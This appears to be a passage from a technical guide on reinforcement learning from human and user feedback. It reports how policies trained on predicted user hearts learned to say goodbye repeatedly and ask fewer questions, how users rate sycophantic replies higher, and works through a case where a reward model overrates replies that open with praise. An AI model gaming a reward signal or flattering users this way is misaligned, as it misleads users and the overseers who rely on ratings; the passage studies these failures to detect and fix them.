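User ratings are attractive as preference data because they are free, plentiful and always about the current policy. Meta tested them on a large scale in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would give a reply from Meta's assistant a heart, which happens for about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three policies that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to that prediction.

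| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and in some conversations it did so turn after turn while the user was still writing. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Average length changed by no more than 2%, so a team that monitored only length would have missed these changes.

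The 28% rise amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. With a million prompts for each policy, the margin of error was about 9% of the starting rate, so the trial could barely detect the smaller rise. The true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats prompts from the same user as independent.

The predicted hearts worked much better as a check than as a target. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts and the change in hearts in live trials. None of those versions had been trained on the prediction. Such training can teach a policy to exploit the predictor's errors, so the correlation may not hold for policies trained that way.

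Nie and colleagues came to distrust ratings for similar reasons. Their users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the rating model learned to score long answers above useful questions. Users also gave it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The share of positive ratings differed so much between kinds of request that the model could predict ratings well from the kind of request alone, regardless of the reply's quality. The team now uses predicted ratings only to help select training examples. It cites version 12 as one reason, which suggests that such predictions may have contributed to that failure.

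In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies, both when they read about invented situations and when they talked to the model themselves. A live trial that counts ratings would therefore tend to favour the more sycophantic of two policies, even though the same research found that sycophantic replies could make people's judgement worse.

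If people return more often after a round, that isn't good evidence that the round has helped. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, and that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused the problems, or people with problems may have used it more.

A better trial would measure what people do with the answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) has a suitable design, in which people work with versions of an assistant that range from objective to strongly sycophantic, and researchers record changes in opinion, confidence and the quality of finished writing as well as approval. For everyday use, a team can send a sample of rated replies to annotators who don't see the ratings, and train on the annotators' labels. The team then uses the ratings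 only to find replies worth judging.

### From symptom to next step

When a check fails, the right response depends on which part of the loop is at fault. The table gives a first guess.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model prefers the candidate much more often than annotators do | The reward model overrates something the candidate now does | Collect new pairs on the candidate's responses and retrain the reward model |
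| The reward model gets clear pairs wrong, and the team already has labels on similar responses | The reward model hasn't trained on the newest labels | Retrain the reward model |
| A grader fails gold items, and adjudicators side with the grader | Gold labels are wrong or follow an old rule | Repair the gold set |
| Annotators disagree about a feature, or like it in each reply but not in every reply | The guidelines lack a rule | Revise a rule and relabel the affected pairs |
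| Annotators prefer the candidate, but the live trial goes badly | The annotators' prompts or standards differ from those of users | Hold the release and collect new pairs on recent live prompts |
| Users like the candidate, but testers are uneasy | Users reward something the team doesn't want | Hold the release and write a test for the suspected fault |
| A released version is doing harm | The checks missed a fault | Roll back to a version that passes a test for that fault |

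Suppose the reward model scores a candidate higher on 69% of prompts. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, annotators choose it only 49% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. This result matches the first row of the table. The annotators still match the anchor labels as often as they did last round, so their standard hasn't changed and the gold set needs no repair.

The style measures offer a lead. Average length is the same, but the share of replies that open by praising the user's question has risen from 6% to 32%. The team splits the 1,000 pairs accordingly:

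| Pairs | Number | Reward model prefers the candidate | Annotators prefer the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the candidate's reply opens with praise | 300 | 88% | 42% |
| All others | 700 | 61% | 52% |
| **All pairs** | **1,000** | **69%** | **49%** |

The reward model gives much higher scores to responses that contain praise, but annotators mildly dislike it. Annotators split almost evenly on the other pairs, so the rest of the round may have achieved little.

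Before ordering labels, the team reads the annotators' reasons. Some call the praise warm and others call it padding, and the guidelines don't mention praise. This is the case in the fourth row of the table, and the team has to deal with it first. The maintainer drafts a rule that praise counts in a reply's favour only when it is specific and deserved, and takes the rule through the revision cycle.

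The team then collects 2,000 pairs in which only one reply opens with praise, adds them to the existing data and retrains the reward model. The team starts the next candidate from the current policy rather than the failed one, because the policies in Wolf and colleagues' simulation couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation.

In the next check, 9% of replies open with praise. The reward model scores the new candidate higher on 54% of prompts, and annotators prefer it in 57% of 1,000 new pairs. Random errors alone could put the reward model's figure below the annotators', so the candidate can go to a live trial. The team shouldn't require thumbs-up ratings to rise in the trial, because some users may have enjoyed the praise.

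If the team had released the first candidate because of its 69% win rate, it would have to start with the last row, checking that the older version doesn't have the same habit and then restoring that version. It would then work through the other steps.
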